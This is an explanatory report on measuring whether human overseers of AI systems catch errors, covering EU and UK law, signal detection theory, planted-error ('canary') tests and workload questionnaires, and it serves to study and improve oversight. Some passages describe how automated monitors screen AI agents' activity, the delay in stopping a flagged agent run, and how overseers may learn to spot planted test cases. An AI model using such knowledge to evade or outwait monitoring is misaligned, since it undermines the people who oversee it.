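# Measuring whether human overseers can actually oversee AI systems

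## What does the law ask of a human overseer?

A human overseer watches an AI system's outputs or actions and steps in when they are wrong or harmful. Legislators have turned to overseers as a safeguard for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. They reason that a person may catch some of these systems' errors before anyone is harmed.

*Meaningful human involvement*, part of a March 2026 report on recruitment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example. An employer uses a tool that asks job applicants questions, scores their answers and marks each applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every score and open every applicant's answers, and she was trained to review all the scores. In practice she focuses on the green applicants, may open some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red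 ones before rejecting them. The ICO frequently saw signs of the same habit among the employers it spoke to.

Suppose the tool gives a strong applicant a red score by mistake, and the manager rejects that applicant with a click. The employer's records show the same human decision whether she read the application for five minutes or glanced at it for a second. Counting how often she disagrees with the tool would not help much, because she could look independent by rejecting a dozen applicants with green scores while missing every strong applicant with a red one. To learn whether her check works, someone has to know which scores were wrong and whether she noticed.

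### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 14 requires human oversight for both groups, but it does not apply yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing Article 14's wording. An online edition of the Act now lists Article 14 as taking effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

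The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, first requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider, which develops the system, can build oversight measures into it or specify measures for the deployer, which uses it. Paragraph 4 lists five things that an overseer must be able to do.

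- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. Of the five, this comes closest to catching errors.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. The duty stops at awareness. A manager can know all about the tendency and still wave the red scores through.
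- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. For the hiring manager this would include knowing what a red score stands for and which answers brought it about.
- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must be able to advance a red applicant.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar. This matters more for a machine on a factory floor than for a scoring tool.

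Under Article 14, overseers must be "enabled" to do these things, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could reasonably argue that it complies by supplying a clear dashboard, a good manual and a working override button. These don't guarantee that the overseer will catch errors, and Article 14 sets no required catch rate (the share of the AI system's errors that the overseer detects), minimum time per case or maximum caseload. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 14 contains no equivalent requirement for the overseer's accuracy.

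Paragraph 5 does contain one quantity. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The requirement also doesn't measure how carefully the two people check. If both trust the system's match and barely look at the images, the deployer has met the required number but learned very little about the match.

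There is a reasonable case for leaving the numbers out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) interprets the opening paragraph of Article 14 as setting a minimum level of effectiveness. Its own definition of effective oversight is deliberately vague because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and control. A person supervising a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applications may only need to be able to set the ranking aside and report the problem. No single catch rate would suit both. Still, a minimum without a value is hard to use. The paper calls the question of how much effectiveness is enough open and important, but leaves it out of scope. Deployers preparing for December 2027 will have to decide for themselves unless regulators or technical standards set the level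 first.

### What Article 26 leaves to the deployer

Deployers set overseers' caseloads and shifts, but Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives no figures for either. It requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

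These duties govern more of what happens in the workplace than Article 14 does. An employer who hands the red pile to an untrained temp with no power to overturn a score would plainly breach them. But Article 26 doesn't quantify "necessary support", and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. Suppose a trained and fully authorised manager has to review 400 applications in an eight-hour day. Without a break, she has 72 seconds for each. Article 26 doesn't establish whether that is enough time, and the logs wouldn't show it either, since they can record that she accepted a score without recording whether the score was right.

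### The UK test of meaningful involvement

UK data protection law instead applies different rules to a decision about a person depending on whether a human had a real part in it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that these took effect on 5 February 2026. The old article prohibited most decisions that a machine made alone and that had serious effects on people, while the new ones generally allow such decisions if the organisation applies safeguards.

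According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and it is solely automated. Article 22A now defines "solely automated" as "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO looks for someone who can exercise real influence before the decision applies and who has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count. Neither do psychologists and managers who helped configure a scoring model, because they did so long before there were any real applicants and could not change a particular result.

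The special rules apply only when a decision lacks meaningful human involvement. The organisation must then apply safeguards by giving people information about the decision, letting them make representations, providing human intervention and letting them contest the result. This gives employers a reason to believe that their managers are meaningfully involved.

The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*. Most believed that their tools supported decisions without making them, and they generally required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. The ICO concluded from the evidence that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show how they had kept managers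 from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. In the red, amber and green case, the ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though a manager clicked on each one.

A single hiring round can therefore contain both kinds of decision, if a manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers but a machine in effect rejects another candidate. The ICO wants meaningful human involvement in the decision on every candidate, including those with low scores. In its example of a process that passes, a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides on each person.

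This is a more demanding test than Article 14 in one respect, because it covers what the manager does as well as what the software permits her to do. But it doesn't cover how well she does it. A recruiter who reads every file and then agrees with every mistaken red score has been meaningfully involved, even though strong applicants are still rejected. The ICO's findings are good evidence that many managers hardly looked at low-scoring candidates, but they don't show how many suitable people those managers turned away, or how many a more careful manager would have kept.

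Organisations report much more checking when surveys ask them about it. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Only 2% reported no oversight. The research covers all AI use, not just recruitment, so the figures do not directly contradict the ICO's findings. But the employers in the recruitment review would also have sincerely said that their managers checked the scores.

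The ICO has apparently not yet published its final UK guidance on where the line falls. It published a draft on 31 March 2026, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous version stays available until the new one is final. The consultation has closed, and the timetable in the ICO's *Technology* lists the final version for "Winter 2026". On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is to follow. In the spring, the law firm Burges Salmon expected the code before the end of the year, in its commentary *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026).

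Large fines can depend on whether a human took part in a decision. The EU's own data protection law keeps the older prohibition, and in October 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because the company's systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer reviews. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has appealed. The authority found these decisions fully automated, so it did not have to decide whether an employee clicking "approve" on every deactivation would have counted as human involvement.

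### Effective and nominal oversight

Such an employee provides nominal oversight, which exists on paper but changes few or no harmful outcomes. Effective oversight lowers the likelihood or severity of harm from the AI system. This second definition follows *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to mitigate its risks, and it judges effectiveness by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". It also warns that poor design can produce an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for harm but lacks the means to prevent it.

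Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an overseer can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person notices that an output is inadequate and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. This last requirement matters because overseers can also do harm. A manager who reversed every score would undo all of the tool's mistakes but also all of its correct judgements.

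In principle, oversight should be judged by how much harm it prevents, but this is hard to measure. When a hiring system wrongly gives a strong applicant a red score, the applicant takes a job elsewhere and the employer never learns of the loss. Even when the harm is visible, showing that the overseer reduced it means estimating what would have happened without her. Error catching is easier to observe and comes one step earlier. It doesn't always prevent harm, since a manager may spot a wrong score and find that nobody acts on her objection, but an overseer who catches no errors can prevent very little of the harm that errors cause.

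### Four conditions, and where workload and vigilance fit

Psychologists and engineers have long studied people who monitor machines, and two of their concepts might help here. Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. Researchers ask people to report it, or infer it from behaviour or signals in the body. Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention over a long period in order to detect rare events. A manager who has already reviewed 300 applications that day may be overloaded or may have stopped paying attention. If a questionnaire or sensor could detect this, perhaps an employer or regulator could use it to find out that the oversight had become nominal.

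How much of the problem such measures could address depends on what an overseer needs to be effective. Sterz and colleagues, who share Gaube and colleagues' view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

An overseer needs causal power, meaning that her actions can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button does not work or if her workplace ignores her objections by default. Measures of workload and vigilance cannot show whether she has it, because an alert, comfortable overseer with a broken stop button would still score very well.

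The second condition is epistemic access, which means that the overseer must know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would mitigate it. Most of this knowledge comes from training, expertise in the subject, and a system whose outputs she can understand. Fatigue and overload can take some of it away, because a tired person absorbs less of what is on the screen, but they cannot explain why she never had the knowledge in the first place. If the dashboard shows a colour and hides the answers behind it, even a well-rested overseer cannot see that the colour is wrong.

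Workload and vigilance fit most naturally under the third condition, self-control. Sterz and colleagues define this as the overseer's ability to decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through, including the ability to keep her attention on the task. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep would have the same effect. In cases like these, the overseer may have good controls and good information and want to do well, but still fail when she needs to act.

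The last condition, fitting intentions, requires the overseer to want to mitigate the risks while giving due weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to find the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the hiring tool. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. Paperwork can create a similar conflict, since an overseer who must file a report after each override may let doubtful outputs stand. An overseer may also be prejudiced and override good outputs on purpose. A measure of mental effort would not distinguish her from a conscientious colleague working equally hard.

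The conditions overlap. In the table where Sterz and colleagues match common problems to conditions, exhaustion and automation bias each count against self-control, epistemic access and fitting intentions. Time pressure appears under causal power and epistemic access rather than self-control, since a person with only seconds to respond may not reach the button in time or may not understand a warning. The table is a set of reasoned expectations, and the paper gives no estimate of how large any of these effects are.

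Automation bias can also affect overseers who are not tired. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system performs well, since it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can become a habit, which earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". A rested manager with a light caseload could develop it, and her workload score would not show it.

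A workload or vigilance score is therefore a proxy measure. It records something that people think affects error catching, not error catching itself. An outcome measure would be the share of wrongly scored applicants whom the manager noticed. The proxy is easier to collect because nobody needs to know which applicants the tool scored wrongly. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of effective oversight unless research has tied it to missed errors in work of the same kind. Without that research, an employer with a file of good workload or vigilance scores still does not know how many strong applicants were rejected after the tool marked them red.

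## How can error catching be measured directly?

We can measure the hiring manager's catch rate by comparing her decisions with a set of scores that someone else has already marked right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, can be used to quantify that comparison. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose the theory as a framework for oversight, using "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

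### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Each time an overseer accepts or rejects an output, one of four things happens.

- A hit: the output is wrong and she rejects it.
- A miss: the output is wrong and she accepts it.
- A false alarm: the output is right and she rejects it.
- A correct acceptance: the output is right and she accepts it. Psychologists confusingly call this a "correct rejection", because she has rejected the idea that something is wrong.

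The manager's catch rate is her hits divided by the number of wrong outputs, and her false alarm rate is her false alarms divided by the number of right outputs. Neither rate means much alone, since a manager who rejects every score has a catch rate of 100%.

The theory supposes that every output gives the overseer some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs usually give a stronger impression than right ones, but the two groups overlap because some mistakes look plausible and some correct ones look odd. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that the two groups give her. Her response criterion, c, is the strength above which she rejects an output, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

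d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 5% becomes about −1.64. If d′ is 0, the overseer rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, and d′ rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The value of c is positive if she leans towards accepting outputs and negative if she leans towards rejecting them. The formulas assume that her impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test that assumption.

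Suppose the tool scores 10,000 applicants and gets 100 of the scores wrong. The manager has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, her d′ is 2.49 and her c is 0.40.

Six months later her catch rate has dropped to 60%. If her false alarm rate has also dropped, to 1.25%, then d′ is still 2.49 but c has risen to 0.99. She can tell good scores from bad as well as ever, but she now wants more evidence before she rejects one. This may be because her employer has started requiring a written report after each override, a requirement it could drop. If her false alarm rate has instead risen to 14.5%, c is still 0.40 but d′ has fallen to 1.31. Right and wrong scores now look more alike to her, and dropping the report wouldn't change that. She may need better information, more training or a rest.

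| Overseer | Errors caught (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 9,900) | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager at the start | 80 | 495 | 5.75% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, more reluctant to reject | 60 | 124 | 1.8% | 2.49 | 0.99 |
| Later, less able to tell | 60 | 1,436 | 15.0% | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| Someone rejecting at random | 6 | 569 | 5.75% | 0 | 1.58 |

A single accuracy score can hide this difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models acting as overseers, notes that a judge's accuracy may change because it detects errors better or because it flags them more readily. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar case for people who use AI decision support. Two forensic analysts, for example, may perform equally well while requiring very different amounts of evidence.

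A high criterion can be appropriate. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the best criterion from the overseer's sensitivity, how common the signal is, and the value of each outcome. If correct decisions are given a value of zero, the hiring manager's best c is ln(99 × r) / d′, where 99 is the ratio of right to wrong outputs and r is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c is 1.85, and she would catch only about 27 of the 100 errors while rejecting about 10 right scores. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best c is 0, and she would catch about 89 errors while rejecting roughly 1,060 right scores.

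So a regulator who demands a high catch rate when errors are rare is taking a position on costs, and often a sensible one. If a false alarm means ten minutes spent reading an application again and a miss means that a strong applicant loses a job, the manager should reject readily. Accuracy matters as well. In a model of people taking advice from an AI, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that readiness to accept the advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. (Its c has the opposite sign to the one here, because it counts acceptance as the positive response.)

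### Why an override rate is not enough

Most employers don't know which scores were wrong, but they can easily count how many the manager rejected. At the start she rejected 80 wrong scores and 495 right ones, a total of 575, which is an override rate of 5.75%. A colleague who rejected 575 scores at random, without opening an application, would be expected to catch about 6 errors. The manager caught about 14 times as many, but the two would look equally careful on a dashboard that shows only override rates.

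An override rate alone therefore cannot show that oversight is effective, although a rate of zero can show that it isn't, because an overseer who never rejects anything has caught no errors. A falling rate is harder to interpret. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking whether an overseer disagrees with an AI agent less often over time, which could be a sign that she is deferring to it. But she would also disagree less often if the agent were making fewer mistakes, and the override rate doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

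A good catch rate doesn't guarantee better decisions. If each rejection only prompts a second look, the manager's 495 false alarms take up time. If each rejection reverses the tool's decision, she corrects 80 wrong results but creates 495 new ones, raising the total from 100 to 515. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) offers two possible standards for success: the person and AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. If the manager's rejections are final, she fails the first standard. Whether she meets the second depends on how well she would have judged the applicants without the tool.

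### How to run a planted-error test

An auditor can find missed errors by rechecking accepted outputs, but this is slow when errors are rare. The manager accepted 9,425 scores, of which 20 were wrong, so an auditor would have to recheck about 470 on average to find one miss. A tester can avoid this search by planting a known error in the overseer's normal stream of cases and checking whether she catches it.

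In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend putting known-bad AI outputs into the approval stream and measuring how many the overseers catch. US regulators already require similar tests in clinical laboratories and at airports, where security staff see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens. Software engineers also test their own tests this way. The developer in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), who said "I don't trust a test just because it passes," recreated earlier failures to confirm that the automated checks would detect them.

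The tester first chooses the errors, ideally from a record of mistakes the system has really made, and varies how hard they are to see. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is a useful example, although its reviewers were AI systems. For each scientific paper, it prepared one clean copy and three copies with errors. Each altered copy normally contained one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one citation error. Across the three copies, each type appeared once in a subtle, a clear and a blatant form. The study spread the twelve errors over three copies because a real paper typically has few.

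The direction of an error can matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that had been marked 5 out of 10. The right mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, and the researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended 22% further from the right mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the stated source made no statistically significant difference. A hiring test with only undeserved green scores could therefore miss a weakness in catching undeserved red ones.

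Testers next need to know the right answer for each case. Goulas and colleagues labelled each of the student's five answers correct or incorrect in the material itself, so that anyone could work out the fair mark. Reid and colleagues note that a constructed case comes with a known answer, while a case from past work needs a careful evaluation, with enough time and resources, to establish the answer. Testers can then compare that evaluation with what overseers catch under their normal load.

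Someone should also check that the planted mistake is really a mistake, because if knowledgeable people can't agree that an output is wrong, an overseer who accepts it hasn't clearly missed anything. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice flaws in machine learning experiments, gave human reviewers an original design and an altered one side by side without saying which was which. The reviewers chose the design they thought was sounder before seeing the planted flaw, then judged the flaw valid, ambiguous or invalid.

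The planted case then has to look like the overseer's other cases. It should arrive through the same queue, at irregular times, with an ordinary file name and timestamp. The overseer may know that her employer runs such tests, but not which cases are tests.

A planted error must also do no harm if the overseer misses it. A false red score could keep a real applicant from getting a job, so the tester should invent the applicant or make sure that no decision goes out until someone has restored the true score. If an AI agent asks its overseer to approve a planted command that deletes a database, the command must not run even if she approves it.

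Scoring an overseer requires counting her false alarms as well as the planted errors she catches. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. The study did not measure false alarms, so its results can't be used to calculate the sensitivity measure d′, and a system that objected to every sentence might have scored 100. A tester therefore also needs cases that someone has checked and found free of errors, because an overseer who rejects an unchecked case may have found a real error. It also helps to ask the overseer what she thought was wrong, since she will sometimes reject a case with a planted error for a bad reason.

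Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and regard a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgement. They suggest that an employer could respond by giving the overseer a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work towards a measure once it becomes a target. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on catching planted errors has a reason to look for those instead of real mistakes.

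### What planted errors can miss

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A tester might change only a qualified applicant's score from green to red, whereas a real mistake may come from a misread job history that also affects the tool's explanation. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* acknowledges that its types of error may not match those that occur naturally in papers. Litvak likewise does not know how his errors compare with those in real papers. Seven of his 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If more of the errors had been omissions, every system would probably have caught a smaller share.

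Planting errors also makes them more common, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the manager reviews 400 applications a day and the tool gets 1% wrong, she encounters four real errors a day. Planting four more a day would double that and might make her more alert than usual. Planting one every other day would change the rate much less, but it would take 118 working days to plant 59.

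Overseers may learn to recognise planted cases, perhaps because invented applicants have oddly neat CVs, and even a suspicion is enough to change how people behave. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that such tests plausibly overstate real detection for this reason. These three problems mostly push the catch rate up, so a poor result is more convincing than a good one. An overseer who misses obvious planted errors while half expecting them is unlikely to do better with subtle real ones.

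Planting errors tests only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error someone has thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a check that could pick up some of the others. Companies would record what kind of human review, if any, each AI-generated output received, then track the defects found later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. This would still miss errors that nobody ever notices. A rise in defects might also mean that the AI is making more mistakes, not that reviewers are catching a smaller share of them.

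The measured catch rate also depends on where the tester plants the flaws. At large AI companies, automated monitors screen the work of AI agents and pass a tiny fraction of it to people. Suppose the monitors flag 60% of planted flaws and human reviewers confirm 80% of those. A test that used only flagged cases would find a catch rate of 80%, but the company as a whole would catch only 48% of the flaws. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that neither the monitors nor the people catch. Apollo has run tests of this kind on the automated monitors, but as of November 2026 no published equivalent for the human reviewers was known.

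### How many planted errors a test needs

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the manager catches 8 of 10 planted errors, her measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, runs from about 49% to 94%, so she might miss about half of all errors or very few. Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an audit of computer code found all 12 planted defects, but the interval's lower bound was 75.8%.

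Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an overseer misses fewer than 5% of errors. An overseer who missed exactly 5% would catch n planted errors in a row with probability 0.95 to the power n. That probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, so the overseer has to catch all 59 of 59 planted errors. If one miss is allowed, the test needs 93 planted errors. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 planted errors with none missed.

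The 59-error test would also fail many good overseers. Someone who catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching all 59, and someone who catches 97% has a 17% chance. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer to them, but it takes more planted errors and more of everyone's time.

Comparing two oversight designs takes even more planted errors. A tester needs nearly 300 per design to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference between an 80% catch rate and a 70% one. An employer could reach that total by pooling several managers' results, but this would measure the team's catch rate, not each manager's. A manager who catches all six of the errors planted for her could still have a true catch rate as low as 61%. These calculations also assume that each error is an independent trial, so the real uncertainty is wider if most of the misses come from one bad afternoon.

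Perfect scores also cause a problem for d′, because z(100%) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people judging pictures of hazards, used a standard correction that replaces a rate of 100% with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. Ten catches out of ten then count as 95%, and 100 out of 100 as 99.5%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the shorter test gives a d′ of 3.29 and the longer one 4.22, so two perfect records can produce different d′ values only because one test was longer.

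### When there is no agreed right answer

Some outputs have a right answer that is expensive to find. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) notes that health researchers often have to pay panels of experts for reliable judgements, a method they reserve for select clinical studies.

Fairness is harder, because people can agree on every fact about a decision and still disagree about whether it was an error. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two regions. The employer considers 50 from the first region and 25 from the second qualified, and the tool advances exactly those 75. Someone who thinks equally qualified people should have equal chances will see no problem, but someone who thinks both regions should have similar selection rates will see a serious one. If the manager objects, her objection is a false alarm under the first standard and a hit under the second, so her d′ depends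 on which standard is used to score her.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that anyone who applies signal detection theory to unfairness must first choose a standard. The AI Act doesn't specify whose standard to use. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a provider that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups and uses them to detect unfairness in its own hiring tool. They ask whether the provider's interpretation would bind the deployer's overseer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, so a tester can't avoid choosing by requiring all of them.

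If the deployer writes down its standard in advance, a planted-error test can still measure how well overseers apply that standard, though not whether it is the right one. Some decisions are also wrong under nearly any standard, such as giving different scores to two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. An overseer who sees both applications and accepts both scores has missed an error.

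Other unfairness appears only across many decisions, which is why Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of what to monitor in aggregate. To test whether overseers catch it, the employer would have to plant an unfair pattern in a whole batch of scores, and each batch would count as only one trial. At 200 scores per batch, 59 trials would require 11,800 scores.

### Catching an error in time

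An overseer with a working override can still be too late. The manager may object to a red score on Thursday when the system already sent the rejection email on Wednesday. Gaube and colleagues therefore separately require that an intervention that deals with the risk be available at that moment.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest timing the whole process, from the AI's action to an automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. They describe an incident at OpenAI in which the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A test that measured only the time until review began would have looked excellent because it left out this last delay, which was by far the longest.

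Delays can also grow suddenly. At Anthropic, people review about 50 records of agent activity a week. At that pace, reviewers would need 100 weeks to clear 5,000 flags from an incident. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but a catch rate measured on a day with few flags is little help in predicting how much faster.

A planted-error test can measure whether an overseer stops the system in time if the tester lets the case continue after she objects. The tester would record when she noticed the error, when she tried to stop the system and when it actually stopped, and would count a success only if it stopped before the harm would have occurred. For the invented applicant with the false red score, the tester would check whether the manager's objection reached the system before the rejection email would have gone out.

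## What do workload and vigilance measures record?

Planting enough errors to estimate one manager's catch rate could take months. Proxy measures of workload and vigilance are much quicker to collect. A tester can ask the manager how hard the work was, time her reactions, record signals from her brain, eyes or heart, or look for patterns in the log of her decisions. The tester has to know what each measure records before asking whether any of them predict missed errors.

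### The NASA questionnaire

The best-known workload measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and her colleagues developed for aviation in the 1980s. NASA's manual describes six scales. The person rates each one by marking a line with 20 intervals, which gives a score from 0 to 100.

- Mental demand: how much thinking, searching and deciding the task required.
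- Physical demand: how much bodily work it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure she felt.
- Performance: how successful she thinks she was. This scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means that she thinks she did badly.
- Effort: how hard she had to work to do as well as she did.
- Frustration: how insecure, annoyed or stressed she felt.

The six scales don't matter equally in every job, so she also compares them in pairs. From each of the 15 possible pairs, she picks the scale that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. She gives new ratings after each spell of work but needs to choose the weights only once for each type of task.

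The hiring manager might answer like this after a morning of 200 applications:

| Scale | Rating | Times picked | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal demand | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 320 | 15 | 1,040 |

Her weighted score is 1,040 / 15, or about 69. Many researchers leave out the weights and average the six ratings to get a "raw" TLX score, which for her is 320 / 6, or about 53. The raw score is 16 points lower because it counts the physical demand of sitting at a desk as heavily as the pressure of the deadline.

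Researchers disagree about which version is better. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, Hart (2006) surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick". An employer has to keep using the same version, though, or a change of method will look like a change in workload. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether either way of combining the ratings is mathematically legitimate. Averaging assumes that ten points of frustration are equivalent to ten points of time pressure, which the questionnaire cannot establish.

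The performance scale can make an overseer's workload look lighter when she fails to notice errors. A manager who has accepted 20 wrong scores without noticing will probably think that the morning went well. If she therefore rates her performance at 10 instead of 40, her raw score drops by five points.

The questionnaire also leaves out fatigue. An earlier version had nine scales, including one for fatigue, which NASA's researchers dropped because they found it irrelevant to workload. That was sensible for a measure of how demanding a task is, but it means a low TLX score is no evidence that the overseer is rested.

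### What the questionnaire costs and what its scores mean

NASA lets anyone use or adapt the NASA-TLX without permission, on paper or in an app, so the main drawback is the time it takes. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) asked people to fill in the questionnaire and then rate the workload of doing so. The median time was 81 seconds for the ratings alone and 156 seconds with the 15 pairwise comparisons. Median frustration was 40 without the comparisons and 70 with them. Only 17 people completed these two versions, so the figures are rough. In *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload*, a study of brain stimulation during simulated flight, participants filled in the whole questionnaire on a tablet after every 20 minutes of flying, which took only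 about 30 seconds each time.

If the hiring manager spent 81 seconds filling in the questionnaire every hour, she would lose about 11 minutes a day, enough time to review nine applications. She could fill it in once at the end of the day, but a single rating would not distinguish a sleepy half-hour in the afternoon from the rest of the day. One compromise is to replay a recording of the work and stop it at intervals for ratings. According to NASA's manual, ratings given this way closely matched those given during the work in two simulations, one of flying a helicopter and one of supervising an automated system.

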